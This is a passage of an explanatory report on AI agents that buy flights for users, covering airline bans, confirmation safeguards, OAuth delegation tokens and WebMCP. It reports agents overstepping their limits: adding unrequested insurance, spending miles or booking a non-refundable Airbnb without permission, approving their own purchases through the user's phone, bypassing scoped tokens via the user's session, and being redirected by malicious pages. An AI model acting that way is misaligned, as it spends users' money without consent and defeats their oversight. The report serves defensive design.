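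It is also broad. United's website terms count browser extensions and built-in browser features as automated agents, even when a person supervises or approves what they do. Assistive technology and search engines that index public pages are exempt. Customers may still plan a trip with AI if the tool stays off United's site and app. But under the contract that comes with every ticket, United will now cancel without notice any booking that an AI agent made, changed or serviced, though it will honour agents' bookings from before 11 November. If Mara's flight were with United, she could lose her ticket even if she had watched every click.

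United's stated reasons are that sharing account credentials with an assistant "can expose sensitive information" and that the assistant's actions "may result in unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". Biometric Update reported that United acted after seeing such harms, but the words it quotes describe only risks. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* cites a Wall Street Journal report that United had detected relatively few bookings by agents. The concern about credentials applies less to an agent in Mara's browser, which can use the session she has already opened without learning her password.

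United's best argument, quoted in The Tribune's *United Airlines tightens controls on third-party AI agents over data, safety risks*, is that check-in "requires human acknowledgment that bags do not contain banned substances like explosives". Mara's agent doesn't know what she packed. This is a reason to keep agents away from check-in, but it doesn't explain a ban on booking. Commercial motives explain the booking ban better. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "to create another middleman", and the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United would also want to avoid the cost of a surge in flight searches by bots.

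Search Engine Journal notes that United's announcement, FAQ, terms and contract don't explain how the airline detects agents. This matters because the rule covers agents in customers' own browsers. The exemption for assistive technology only protects a customer if United's systems or staff can tell her screen reader from an agent. The ban also removes any reason to sign requests to United, since an operator that declares its agent can expect a refusal. The rule will probably stop the agents that are easiest to recognise and miss many of the rest.

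Biometric Update reports that Delta Air Lines allows agents to book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible, but Delta's own terms don't guarantee that access. An older version of Delta's *Terms of Use* didn't mention AI, but it already barred everyone except authorised sales and travel agents from buying on someone else's behalf. ConductAtlas' *Delta Terms of Use*, which tracks changes to the document, describes two revisions from autumn 2026. The first, which ConductAtlas dates to 22 September, bars bots and similar tools that lack Delta's written permission. The second, from 2 October, makes customers responsible for everything done by an AI assistant they authorise and requires them to cover Delta against any resulting claims. It also says that Delta accepts no liability for the assistant's errors and may refuse to deal with any agent.

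ConductAtlas uses a language model to write its summaries, so the exact wording of the clauses could matter. If the summary is right, Delta has settled in advance who pays for a mistake by any agent it does let in, but it hasn't given agents a right to book.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, was similarly cautious. He told Bloomberg that Delta could recognise automated agents and watched what they did, according to Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week*. His example was an agent looking up fares for a customer, not buying a ticket. He called Delta's approach "a bit more nuanced" than that of companies with a black-and-white policy. His claim that Delta can recognise agents is more plausible for agents that run in the cloud than for those that run in customers' own browsers.

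So Mara could lose her ticket at United because of her agent. At Delta, she would probably keep the ticket but have to pay for the insurance. Neither policy would have stopped the agent from buying it.

### Limits that apply whoever is clicking

Some companies let agents prepare a purchase but want a person to finish it. Travel Noire reports that Southwest Airlines lets ChatGPT users search and compare its flights, then sends them to its own website to pay. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, added a line to its merchants' robots.txt files against any process that completes payment "without a final review step". Digiday's *Shopify has quietly set boundaries for 'buy-for-me' AI bots on merchant sites* quotes a Shopify engineer, Ilya Grigorik, who described the text as a comment for curious humans and not a new rule for bots. But with either approach, an agent in Mara's browser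 can go through the last page as well, and the site may not notice.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) assumes that a service often won't know whether a person or an agent is using it. He recommends checking signatures and permissions where they exist. Otherwise, he wants services to put safeguards on consequential actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation prompt, a receipt and a way to undo. He also advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

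The limits work without a detector, so they also apply to the 200 agents that the hypothetical detector missed. They would protect Mara from a thief with her password, or from her own carelessness. But everyone who books a flight has to put up with them.

Mara's booking is a hard test, because the mistake is small and every individual step looks normal.

A spending cap wouldn't help here, because €292 is well below any sensible airline cap on a return flight. Caps help with larger errors. If Sarah's airline had required approval for any redemption above 20,000 miles, her assistant couldn't have spent 120,000 miles overnight on its own.

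A fresh confirmation could work if the airline asks Mara somewhere the agent can't answer, such as on her phone. If the question is on the payment page, the agent can click "yes" along with everything else. The question also has to itemize the charges. Mara would probably say yes to "Pay €292?", since she had expected to pay up to €300. "Fare €280, travel insurance €12" gives her a chance to spot the extra before she pays for it.

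In a live booking involving Travelport and Mastercard, the customer approved a specific flight and amount, and the payment would have failed if the details had not matched, according to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*. If Mara had approved €280 this way before her agent reached the insurance box, the extra €12 would have stopped the payment.

A receipt comes too late to prevent the purchase, but it still helps if it lists the insurance separately and goes straight to Mara, because an agent that missed the box on the page may also leave the insurance out of its report to her. She then needs a way to undo the mistake. Cancelling a €12 policy on the same day should be cheap for everyone, but cancelling a non-refundable ticket is not. Agents do make non-refundable bookings. Biometric Update mentions internal chats, obtained by Reuters, in which Meta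 employees reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called this and other problems "isolated incidents".

If customers can easily reverse an action, a receipt and an undo button may be enough. If they can't, the site should ask them before going ahead. Asking about every action would soon teach people to approve without reading, and their approval might then be weak evidence of what they wanted.

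The weak point in Loosemore's scheme is that the rule in his summary diagram, "No signature, no entry", applies only to agents that arrive openly, which an agent using Mara's session does not. If declared agents face more checks than ordinary customers do, operators have another reason not to declare theirs. A site can reduce this problem by setting the same caps and confirmations for both, and by giving declared agents a benefit, such as fewer CAPTCHAs.

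A message to Mara's phone also doesn't guarantee that Mara herself will answer it. Loosemore notes that some agents work inside mobile apps or use permissions that the phone's operating system already has. If her agent can read her messages and open the airline's app, it may be able to approve its own purchase.

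## How can a website check whom an agent acts for and what it may do?

Only a record of Mara's permission can show the airline whether she sent the agent using its booking page and what she allowed it to do. Many agents provide no such record because they log in as Mara. A spending cap can't replace the record, because it works the same way whoever is clicking.

### Acting as Mara or acting for Mara

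An agent that uses Mara's password or sends her session cookie impersonates her, even if she agreed to it. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as the case where the recipient, here the airline, cannot distinguish the agent from the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the airline can see that it represents Mara.

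The airline's log shows the difference. For the same booking, it might contain one of these entries:

```
password or cookie    user=mara-58213
impersonation token   user=mara-58213  scope=flights:book
delegation token      user=mara-58213  scope=flights:book  actor=agent.example
```

A token is a string that a program presents instead of a password. The first entry is what the airline would have recorded if Mara had clicked every button herself. The second token covers only bookings, so it gives the agent less power than her password would, but it hides the agent just as well. Jones and colleagues note that a server can limit impersonation to certain actions, a period of time or a single use, so a token with narrow permissions can still hide the agent.

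When Mara complains about the insurance, the airline can find out which service to contact only from the third entry. That entry records which token arrived but doesn't show who held it. If a thief copies the token and replays it, the airline will record the agent's name next to the thief's booking. Some systems prevent this by tying the token to a private key, which the sender must also prove it holds.

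The main advantage of impersonation over delegation is that it works on any site with a login page, while delegation requires the site to build support for it.

### How OAuth lets a program in without the password

Many sites already have part of what they need in OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

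In OAuth's vocabulary, Mara is the user and her agent is the client, the program that wants access. The airline runs an authorization server, which logs users in and issues access tokens, and a booking system, which accepts them. A token's scope is a list of short labels for what it allows. The process usually goes like this:

1. The agent sends Mara to the airline's authorization server, along with its client identifier and the scopes it wants, such as `flights:search` and `flights:book`.
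2. Mara logs in on the airline's own page. The page names the agent and lists the scopes, and she approves or refuses.
3. The server sends the agent a short-lived code through her browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The booking system checks the token and its scope before doing anything.

The agent never needs Mara's password, and the airline can let her cancel the agent's access without changing her password. But an agent in her browser could click "Approve" itself, so the consent page, like a payment confirmation, should appear somewhere the agent can't reach.

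This covers much of the problem when one agent deals with one airline, and Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. It works less well when a program other than the one Mara approved makes the booking, for instance because her assistant passes the job to a specialised flight service.

### A token that names both Mara and her agent

RFC 8693 lets a program trade tokens it already has for a new one. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Mara, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. Without the actor token, it can get only an impersonation token. With both, the server still decides whether the new token will name the agent. The subject token can include a `may_act` field with the name of the party allowed to act for Mara, and the server can compare this name with the actor token.

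For Mara's booking, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "exp": 1796126400,
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "sub": "mara-58213",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" }
}
```

The first `sub` (subject) identifies Mara's account, and the `sub` inside `act` (actor) identifies her agent. The other fields give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the expiry time (noon UTC on 1 December 2026) and the scope.

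In this example the airline's authorization server signs the token and so vouches for every field. Its grounds for doing so vary.

| Field | What the server relies on |
|---|---|
| `sub` | Mara's login, which the server checked itself |
| `act` | The agent's own token, which the operator or another issuer signed |
| `scope` | What Mara approved, within the airline's own rules |
| `exp` | The server's own choice |

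Mara signs nothing. This arrangement is good enough for the booking system, which only has to trust another part of the same company. It is weaker in a dispute, because the airline's only evidence of Mara's approval is its own record.

Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't check which program is asking for an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. They also explain that an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the server issues a one-hour token at 9:55 and Mara withdraws her permission at 10:00, the agent could keep booking until 10:55 unless the airline has built its own way to pass on the withdrawal.

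### Letting Mara sign the permission

South and colleagues propose that users sign the permission themselves. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a site rely on another company, the OpenID Provider, to log a user in. Google is a familiar example. Mara logs in with the provider and registers her agent there, which an agent vendor could do for her in the background. The agent then works with three tokens:

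- **The user's ID token** is the same one that an ordinary login produces. The provider signs it and so vouches for Mara's identity.
- **The agent-ID token** describes the agent. It may contain just an identifier, or also the agent's abilities and known limitations. The agent's owner controls the keys behind it.
- **The delegation token** authorises this agent to act for this user. Mara signs it, and it contains the limits she set and an expiry time.

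The delegation token also refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each. If someone presented Mara's delegation token with a different agent's token, the hash would not match. The airline checks all three tokens before it lets the agent in.

Mara's signature is better evidence of her permission than the airline's own record, but only if the agent can't use her signing key. Otherwise, the agent could sign a permission for itself in her name. The airline also has to know that the person the provider identifies as Mara owns account 58213.

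South and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Mara might have to sign in separately for every site her agent uses, much as she would when setting up a new email program. The OpenID Provider could see which services her agent visits and build a profile of her. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as the OpenID Provider, which would spare users some effort. But the company running the agent would then also vouch for its user, and a fraudster who deceived the company at sign-up would have a valid identity to present to the airline.

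### Credentials without a central login company

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone that they can show to others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. Mara's bank could issue one confirming her identity, and she could sign another allowing her agent to book a flight. The agent would present both to the airline.

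South and colleagues point out that a credential's holder can show a site only the parts it needs, and that no single provider has to take part in every check. But developers would have to rebuild features that OpenID software already has, such as renewing and revoking tokens. South and colleagues expect a mix of credentials and OpenID to be the most practical.

In such a system, agents and people can identify themselves with a decentralised identifier (DID), an address that leads to a document containing a public key. Whoever controls the matching private key controls the identifier, and no central registrar has to issue it. Ramil and colleagues argue that DIDs suit agents because people can copy and retire agents very quickly, on platforms that share no registrar.

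The ease of creating a DID also limits what it proves. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. A DID lets the airline recognise a returning agent, much as a Web Bot Auth key does, but it doesn't show that the agent acts for a real, reachable person. To show this, Ramil and colleagues add a time-limited delegation from a human principal, but the airline still needs an issuer it trusts to vouch for that human.

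| Method | What the airline has to do | Who vouches for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Her password or cookie | Nothing new | The airline's own login |
| OAuth with token exchange | Run an authorization server, define scopes and decide which agents' tokens to trust | The airline's own login |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | Check all three, choose which providers to trust and match their users to its own accounts | The OpenID Provider |
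| Verifiable credentials and DIDs | Look up identifiers, check signatures and withdrawals, and choose which issuers to trust | The issuer of her credential |

With the last two methods, the airline doesn't have to check Mara's identity itself, but it does have to decide whose checks to trust. A large airline can keep its own list of trusted issuers, but a small shop would probably rely on another company's list, as most sites already do with signed bots.

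### What the IETF is drafting

IETF participants have written many competing drafts on agents that act for users. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, recommends using existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. The July 2026 version (IETF, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, which is a running program with its own identifier and credentials. If the agent acts for a user, the user delegates authority to it, and the services it visits take the user into account when deciding what to allow.

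WIMSE, the working group on workload identity, has since adopted the draft. By 9 September 2026, the group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the text by Kasselman and colleagues, and it is the version developers should now look for.

The minutes of the OAuth working group's June 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) count seven drafts on delegation alone. Participants considered combining them and wondered whether it was "way too early". In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards provide useful parts, including the `act` field, but no consistent way to use them across different kinds of token. The basic fields of RFC 8693 are stable, but two companies' systems that use them may still be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

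### When one agent passes the job to another

Suppose Mara's assistant hands the search to a fare finder, which hands the purchase to a checkout agent. Each handoff comes with its own grant of permission.

| Grant | Actions | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara to the assistant | Search, book, change | €300 | Friday, 18:00 |
| The assistant to the fare finder | Search, book | €295 | Thursday, 18:00 |
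| The fare finder to the checkout agent | Book, redeem miles | €400 | Saturday, 18:00 |
| **What the checkout agent may really do** | **Book** | **€295** | **Thursday, 18:00** |

Nobody can pass on authority they don't have. The last row is therefore the intersection of the three grants, meaning only what all of them allow:

effective authority = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃

"Book" is the only action in all three lists, €295 is the lowest limit, and Thursday is the earliest expiry. The fare finder's grant of €400 and Mara's air miles has no effect, because the fare finder had no authority to grant either. Working correctly, it would have granted the checkout agent no more than €295. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft requirements document, calls this narrowing attenuation.

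Mara's agent is also limited to what Mara herself has the right to do. An agent with permission to change bookings must not change a stranger's, even if the stranger's booking number appears in its instructions. Reece therefore wants a site to check both what the agent may do and whether its principal is entitled to the particular item the agent is acting on.

RFC 8693 can record the chain by placing one `act` field inside another:

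```
"sub": "mara-58213",
"act": { "sub": "https://checkout.example",
  "act": { "sub": "https://fares.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" } } }
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the assistant, which acted first, is the most deeply nested. But Jones and colleagues specify that the earlier actors are "informational only", and the airline must not use them to decide what to allow. The nested fields also don't contain the limits that each agent passed on. The airline sees a single scope for the whole token, so it can't calculate the intersection of those limits itself. It has to trust that the server that issued the token calculated it correctly.

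This is reasonable if one company runs the whole chain. If four different companies run the assistant, the fare finder, the checkout agent and the airline, verification can fail at several points.

The airline first needs to know who signed the token. If the fare finder's server signed it, the airline can download the server's public key, but the key doesn't show which real company it belongs to. Reece accepts that no mechanism can remove this problem when two organisations first deal with each other, though they need to solve it only once if later keys are linked to the first.

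Next, the airline has to check the limit. The fare finder's signature on a €400 grant is valid. To see that the grant is too high, the airline needs the record of the assistant's €295 grant, which the assistant's company holds. The airline could request that record during the booking, but this would slow down the purchase, fail whenever the company's server was down, and reveal to the company where Mara was shopping.

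Mara's identity can also get lost along the chain. The assistant may know her by an email address, the fare finder by a customer number and the airline by her frequent-flyer account. Unless something protects the link between these identifiers, an agent in the middle can replace her with somebody else. If she cancels the job on Wednesday, every company in the chain has to be told before Thursday evening. A site that avoids live checks has to rely on stored records of withdrawn permissions, and Reece wants a limit on how old those records may be.

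According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets one organisation check all of this locally for a chain that began in another organisation. Reece's draft lists ten requirements for a solution but deliberately doesn't propose one.

Cryptographic tokens can solve part of the problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes tokens that stop anyone further down the chain from expanding the permissions. With such a token, the fare finder could have lowered the €295 limit but not raised it. The airline would still have to understand the limits in the token and know who made the first grant.

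All of these checks assume that the agent can access the site only through its token. If Mara's assistant holds a token with a €300 limit but also runs in a browser where she is logged in, it can ignore the token and spend €1,000 through her session, even though every statement in the token is still true. Reece proposes keeping the user's own sessions away from the agent, or having sites refuse those sessions when an agent uses them. With the second option, the airline would again face the difficulty of recognising an undeclared agent.

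### One program, thousands of running copies

Suppose the operator of Mara's agent runs 10,000 copies at once, all with the same OAuth client identifier. One copy reads a malicious page and starts booking the wrong flights. If the airline sees only the client identifier, it can only block all 10,000 copies or none. A July draft published by the IETF (2026) describes this problem with agent platforms, where "every agent session collapses into one identity".

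At the IETF 127 meeting in November 2026, engineers were still debating what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session to discuss the assumptions behind client identifiers. She writes that people in the field have not always been precise about the difference between software and a running instance of it. The question gets harder when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task.

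The distinction mattered less when a client was a server set up by hand and left running for years. In *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness explains that an agent service now starts and stops many short-lived copies, often on its customers' machines. In his proposed actor profile, `client_id` identifies the registered software, `sub` the person who gave permission, and `act.sub` the party using that permission. In *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*, a draft from May 2026, he suggests that each running copy identify itself to the authorization server with its own signed token. The airline could then see which copy made a booking and block only that one.

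*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) takes a similar approach for platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the platform give each agent an opaque identifier and never reuse it. A receiving server decides once whether to trust the platform's issuer for that customer and doesn't have to register every agent.

These proposals help the airline contain a fault, but the airline has to rely on the platform to label its copies honestly. Blocking a copy also does little good if it ran for two minutes and has already stopped. A copy's identity doesn't show what is influencing it either, because the copy that read the malicious page would have the same valid credential before and after reading it.

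The purpose determines how precisely a site should identify an agent. To investigate Mara's insurance, the airline would want to know which copy of the agent made the booking. Flanagan adds that a site can sometimes confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. That might be enough for a museum selling a timed ticket, but an airline has to know who is flying.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun to work on agent identity. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed NIST's output that April, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance. They thought the paper set a sound direction but that developers could not derive specific controls from it.

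### Why permission to book doesn't mean "no extras"

Suppose Mara's agent has a flawless token with the scope `flights:book`. To make the booking, it sends the airline one of these two orders:

```
{ "fare": 280, "insurance": false }
{ "fare": 280, "insurance": true }
```

A flight booking with insurance and one without both pass the check, because the scope determines only whether the agent may use the booking function, which includes the choice of insurance. RFC 8693 leaves the meaning of each scope to the individual service, so "no extras" can become a scope only if the airline creates and enforces it.

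South and colleagues distinguish between limiting the resources an agent can use and limiting the task it may carry out. A computer can easily enforce a rule about resources, such as "may read this folder but not change it". An open-ended task is much harder to express as a list of permitted operations. Mara gave her agent a task, but `flights:book` is closer to a limit on resources.

A more detailed grant could help. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), who work for a company selling such a system, list limits on purpose, seller, type of transaction, amount and time. Mara's purchase would meet almost any version of these, since she did want to buy from this airline, this week, for under €300. Her grant would need a field made for the purpose:

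```
{ "action": "book_flight", "max_total_eur": 300, "extras": "none" }
```

The airline and Mara would then have to agree on what an extra is. Travel insurance clearly counts. A seat reservation probably does too, unless the airline charges for every seat. A suitcase might be an extra on a weekend trip but a necessity on a two-week one. Another airline may divide its prices differently, so the same field could permit different purchases there.

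Mara is unlikely to write any of this herself. South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn the user's ordinary words into formal rules for the user to review. But the model might translate "no extras" into `"insurance": false`, which looks right and would block the €12 policy but would allow a €15 seat reservation. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors like this, and they leave testing such translations to future work.

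Someone still has to enforce a correct rule. If the airline does, it has to turn down sales of its own insurance. If the operator does, its software has to recognise every extra on every site, whatever the site calls it.

Zhou and Zhang trace the difficulty to how people delegate. Users typically give an agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps as it goes. Permission for one way of reaching the goal doesn't necessarily cover another, so a completed booking doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority. Information the agent finds on the way, such as the ticked insurance box on the airline's page, may influence its choices, but it doesn't add to what the user allowed.

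## Why does a click no longer show what the user wanted?

The airline's answer to Mara's complaint about the insurance is that the box was ticked and somebody pressed "Pay" in her session, which it took as a yes. Websites handle almost every commitment this way, by showing an offer next to a control and treating the use of the control as a decision.

The insurance box might be a single line of HTML, the code that describes a page:

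```
<input type="checkbox" name="insurance" value="yes" checked>
```

The word `checked` makes the box start out ticked, and the airline put it there. When somebody submits the form, the browser sends the fields to the server:

```
fare=280&insurance=yes
```

The server would receive the same text if the box had started empty and Mara had ticked it herself. The airline therefore has to infer her decision from what it knows about the page: the box and its price were on the screen, and she could have cleared the box before pressing the button.

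European Union law rejects this inference for extras sold with flights from EU airports, even when a person clicks. Regulation 1008/2008 requires customers to opt in to such extras, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to cancellation insurance sold by the travel site ebookers. But an empty box wouldn't fully protect Mara, since her agent could tick it, perhaps because the page calls the insurance "recommended".

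### Browsers mark clicks, but not people

For each click, the browser gives the page's scripts an event, a small record of what happened. The event's `isTrusted` property is true if the browser produced the event in response to input and false if a script made it. Browsers also block some actions, such as opening a pop-up window, unless the user has recently clicked or typed.

These marks protect people from the pages they visit, for instance from an advert whose script fakes a click. To do this, the browser only has to distinguish input to the browser from events that a page's script creates. It doesn't have to determine whether the input came from a person or from a program controlling the browser.

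| Who or what clicks "Pay" | `isTrusted` |
|---|---|
| Mara, with her mouse | True |
| An agent that controls the whole computer's mouse | True |
| An agent that sends mouse input through the browser's debugging interface, as Playwright does | True |
| An extension whose script calls the button's `click()` method | False |

The form can go through in all four cases. The airline could refuse clicks marked false, but that would catch only the least sophisticated agents and might also block some extensions that help disabled customers. In the second and third rows, the page receives the same kind of event as if Mara had clicked herself, even if she was in another room and never saw the payment page.

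### What the page shows, what the site can do and what Mara wants

The airline's inference runs together three things that an agent pulls apart.

| | In Mara's booking |
|---|---|
| Presentation: what the page displays, including layout and defaults | A €280 fare, a ticked insurance box and a large "Pay" button |
| Actions: what the site will do on request | Book with insurance, or book without it |
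| User intent: what Mara asked for and would accept | A return flight for at most €300, with no extras |

A visual interface made for people combines presentation with action. A button represents an action and performs it when clicked, and a ticked box shows an offer and sets a value in the order. This is convenient for people, who can learn what a site does by looking at it.

A web page also lets its designers make one action easier than another. In the airline's booking system, tickets with and without insurance differ by one value. On the page, Mara can buy the ticket with insurance in one click, but to buy it without insurance she has to notice the preselected box, understand it and clear it before she pays. An agent that works through the page has to read the sales material to find the controls, and if it overlooks the box, the order includes insurance by default.

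When an agent clicks, Mara may never have known about the offer. The click then shows that the agent chose a control, and the airline needs some other reason to think she wanted the result.

### The case for an interface made for agents

One response is to let agents use a site's actions without its presentation. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) calls this an agentic web interface. Its argument starts with cost and reliability. Screenshots leave out parts of a page, while the page's full code can run to more than a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task reading a million tokens at each step would cost about $40.

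Many sites also have APIs, interfaces that programs use to exchange data with them. Lù and colleagues think these are a poor substitute, because they usually offer far fewer actions than the page does and weren't designed for tasks like re-sorting a list the user is looking at. An agent with a powerful API key might also bypass safeguards such as password prompts.

The proposed interface is meant to be standardised, centred on the user, safe, cheap to host and easy for developers to build, and to send no more data than necessary. A high-level action would work the same way on different sites. Agents would have their own list of permissions, without direct access to card details, and would need the user's explicit confirmation before a destructive action such as deleting an account. The user could pause the agent and change the task at any point. A busy site could also queue agents so that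 they don't slow it down for people.

Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, and standardisation would be the hardest part. Airlines would first have to agree on what counts as an extra. The proposal also does more to separate actions from presentation than to convey intent. The only way it gives a site to learn whether the user wanted an action is to ask the user to confirm it.

### How a page offers tools through WebMCP

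Developers can already test WebMCP, a more modest version of the idea. It is a proposed browser API that lets a page offer agents "tools", functions with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Engineers from Google and Microsoft edit the draft, *WebMCP*, in the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting models to outside services.

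The airline's page could register a booking tool with a script like this:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_flight",
  description: "Books the selected return flight.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      flightId: { type: "string" },
      insurance: { type: "boolean" }
    },
    required: ["flightId", "insurance"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
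  async execute({ flightId, insurance }) {
    return bookFlight(flightId, insurance);
  }
});
```

The `inputSchema` lists what the agent has to supply. `insurance` is required, so the agent has to send true or false and can't accept the insurance by overlooking it. Mara's instruction makes clear which to send.

A call then runs as follows:

1. The browser gives the agent the tools that the open page has registered.
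2. The model reads the names and descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The browser passes the inputs to the tool's `execute` function, which is the airline's own code running in the page.
4. The function does its work, updates the page if the airline has programmed it to, and returns a result for the agent.

The model in Gemini in Chrome receives all of the page's tools again at every planning turn, according to the 25 June minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The browser sits between the page and the agent throughout. Brosset (2026) explains in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* that this lets the browser translate tools into MCP's format and enforce its own security rules.

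A WebMCP tool runs in the user's existing session, so Angie Jones's *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (2026) advises sites to run the same permission checks for a tool call as for any other request. Sharing the session also means that WebMCP doesn't replace impersonation with delegation. When the tool sends a request to the airline's server, the request carries Mara's cookie, just as it would if she had clicked on the page.

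### Turning an existing form into a tool

A site can also convert an ordinary form without writing a script. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, describe the attributes that a developer adds to the HTML. The airline's form might become:

```
<form toolname="bookFlight"
      tooldescription="Books the selected return flight."
      action="/book">
  <label for="ins">Travel insurance, €12</label>
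  <select id="ins" name="insurance" required>
    <option value="">Please choose</option>
    <option value="no">No insurance</option>
    <option value="yes">Add insurance</option>
  </select>
  <button type="submit">Pay</button>
</form>
```

The browser builds the tool's list of inputs from the form's fields, and describes each input with the field's label unless the developer writes another description. When an agent calls the tool, the browser brings the form into view, fills it in and outlines it. Mara then has to press "Pay" herself, unless the developer has added the attribute `toolautosubmit`, in which case the browser submits the form.

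The example uses a drop-down menu because a preselected checkbox could bring the old problem back. An agent might skip an optional input, which could leave the airline's default in place. Marking the checkbox as `required` would be worse, because in HTML the user must tick a required checkbox.

### How a tool can ask the user

In an example from the Web Machine Learning Community Group's explainer, a shopping tool asks the user to confirm before it buys anything. If the user refuses, the tool stops with the message "Purchase cancelled by user." Early drafts called the function that asks the user `requestUserInteraction()`. A 2026 proposal would replace it with `requestUserInput()`, which has three modes.

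| Mode | Where the user answers |
|---|---|
| `interactive` | On the site's own page |
| `form` | In a form that the agent's software displays and passes back |
| `url` | On a web page that the user opens outside the agent's conversation |

On 11 June, the group agreed to specify the `interactive` mode first and keep discussing the other two, according to W3C's minutes. Google's security guidance on its documentation site, Chrome for Developers (2026), still used the old function name on 1 September, so developers should check which version their browser supports.

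The `interactive` mode is the simplest to build but gives the weakest evidence of what Mara wants. Her agent may be able to answer the question itself, as with a confirmation on the payment page. If the agent runs on a remote server while she follows along in a chat app, she may never see the question. The `url` mode handles both problems better because it takes her somewhere the agent isn't working. Dominic Farolino, who works on Chrome and edits the draft, saw value in that but pointed out that a tool can already send the user to another page.

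A site can request a confirmation less directly with the `consequentialHint` in Mara's example. Chrome's guidance recommends this hint for actions like booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user first. An agent can still ignore the hint and go ahead with the booking.

### What the agent flag establishes

WebMCP also lets a page detect that an agent took part in submitting a form. When somebody submits the form, the browser creates a submit event with a true-or-false property called `agentInvoked`. Klepper and Beaufort present this property as a way for sites to adapt to agents, for instance by returning an error message that the agent can use.

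The browser sets this flag for scripts in the page. An ordinary form submission sends the server the fields and their values, but not the properties of the event. If the airline wants the flag in its records, its own script has to copy it into the order, for example through a hidden field:

```
form.addEventListener("submit", (e) => {
  form.elements.viaAgent.value = e.agentInvoked;
});
```

The server receives the value as text from a computer that the airline doesn't control. An extension could change it, and a program could send the order without loading the page. The flag is useful when the browser and the agent both cooperate, but it proves no more than a User-Agent header does. It also doesn't identify the agent, its operator or its principal.

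Doug Parker, who was trying to connect Google's web framework Angular to WebMCP, found further problems in March 2026 (Parker, 2026, *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*). He reported that the flag appears only when somebody submits the form, so the page can't use it to detect when an agent has just filled in the fields. He was also surprised that the flag was true even on forms without `toolautosubmit`, which a person has to submit. François Beaufort of the Chrome team replied that the flag shows whether the browser's agent filled in the form. He liked Parker's alternative names, `agentPopulated` and `agentParticipated`, which describe this better.

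On Beaufort's reading, the flag can't separate the cases that matter most for Mara's insurance.

| What happened | `agentInvoked` |
|---|---|
| The agent used the tool, and the browser submitted the form automatically | True |
| The agent used the tool, then Mara checked every field and pressed "Pay" | True |
| The agent ignored the tool and clicked through the page | False, if the browser saw only ordinary input |
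| Mara did everything herself | False |

In the second row, Mara's approval is good evidence of what she wanted, but the flag is the same as in the first row, where she may have seen nothing. In the third row, the airline would record the agent's purchase as if Mara had made it by hand. The browser can't always correct this because, as Farolino noted at the June meeting, it doesn't always detect when an agent is controlling it.

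Parker's most serious finding was that the browser filled in the fields without sending the usual signals that they had changed. Angular keeps its own copy of a form's data and relies on those signals to update it. Suppose Mara's agent had used such a form to switch the insurance off. The page could have shown "No insurance" while the site's copy still included it, and the site would have used that copy for the order. Someone who checked the screen before paying could still have bought the insurance.

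Beaufort told Parker that a separate event, `toolactivated`, fires before submission and could be a workaround. In Parker's test it fired after submission, which he thought might be a bug. According to the documentation from May, it fires once the fields are filled in. Developers who want to rely on it would need to test it in the version their customers use.

### The draft and the browser trials

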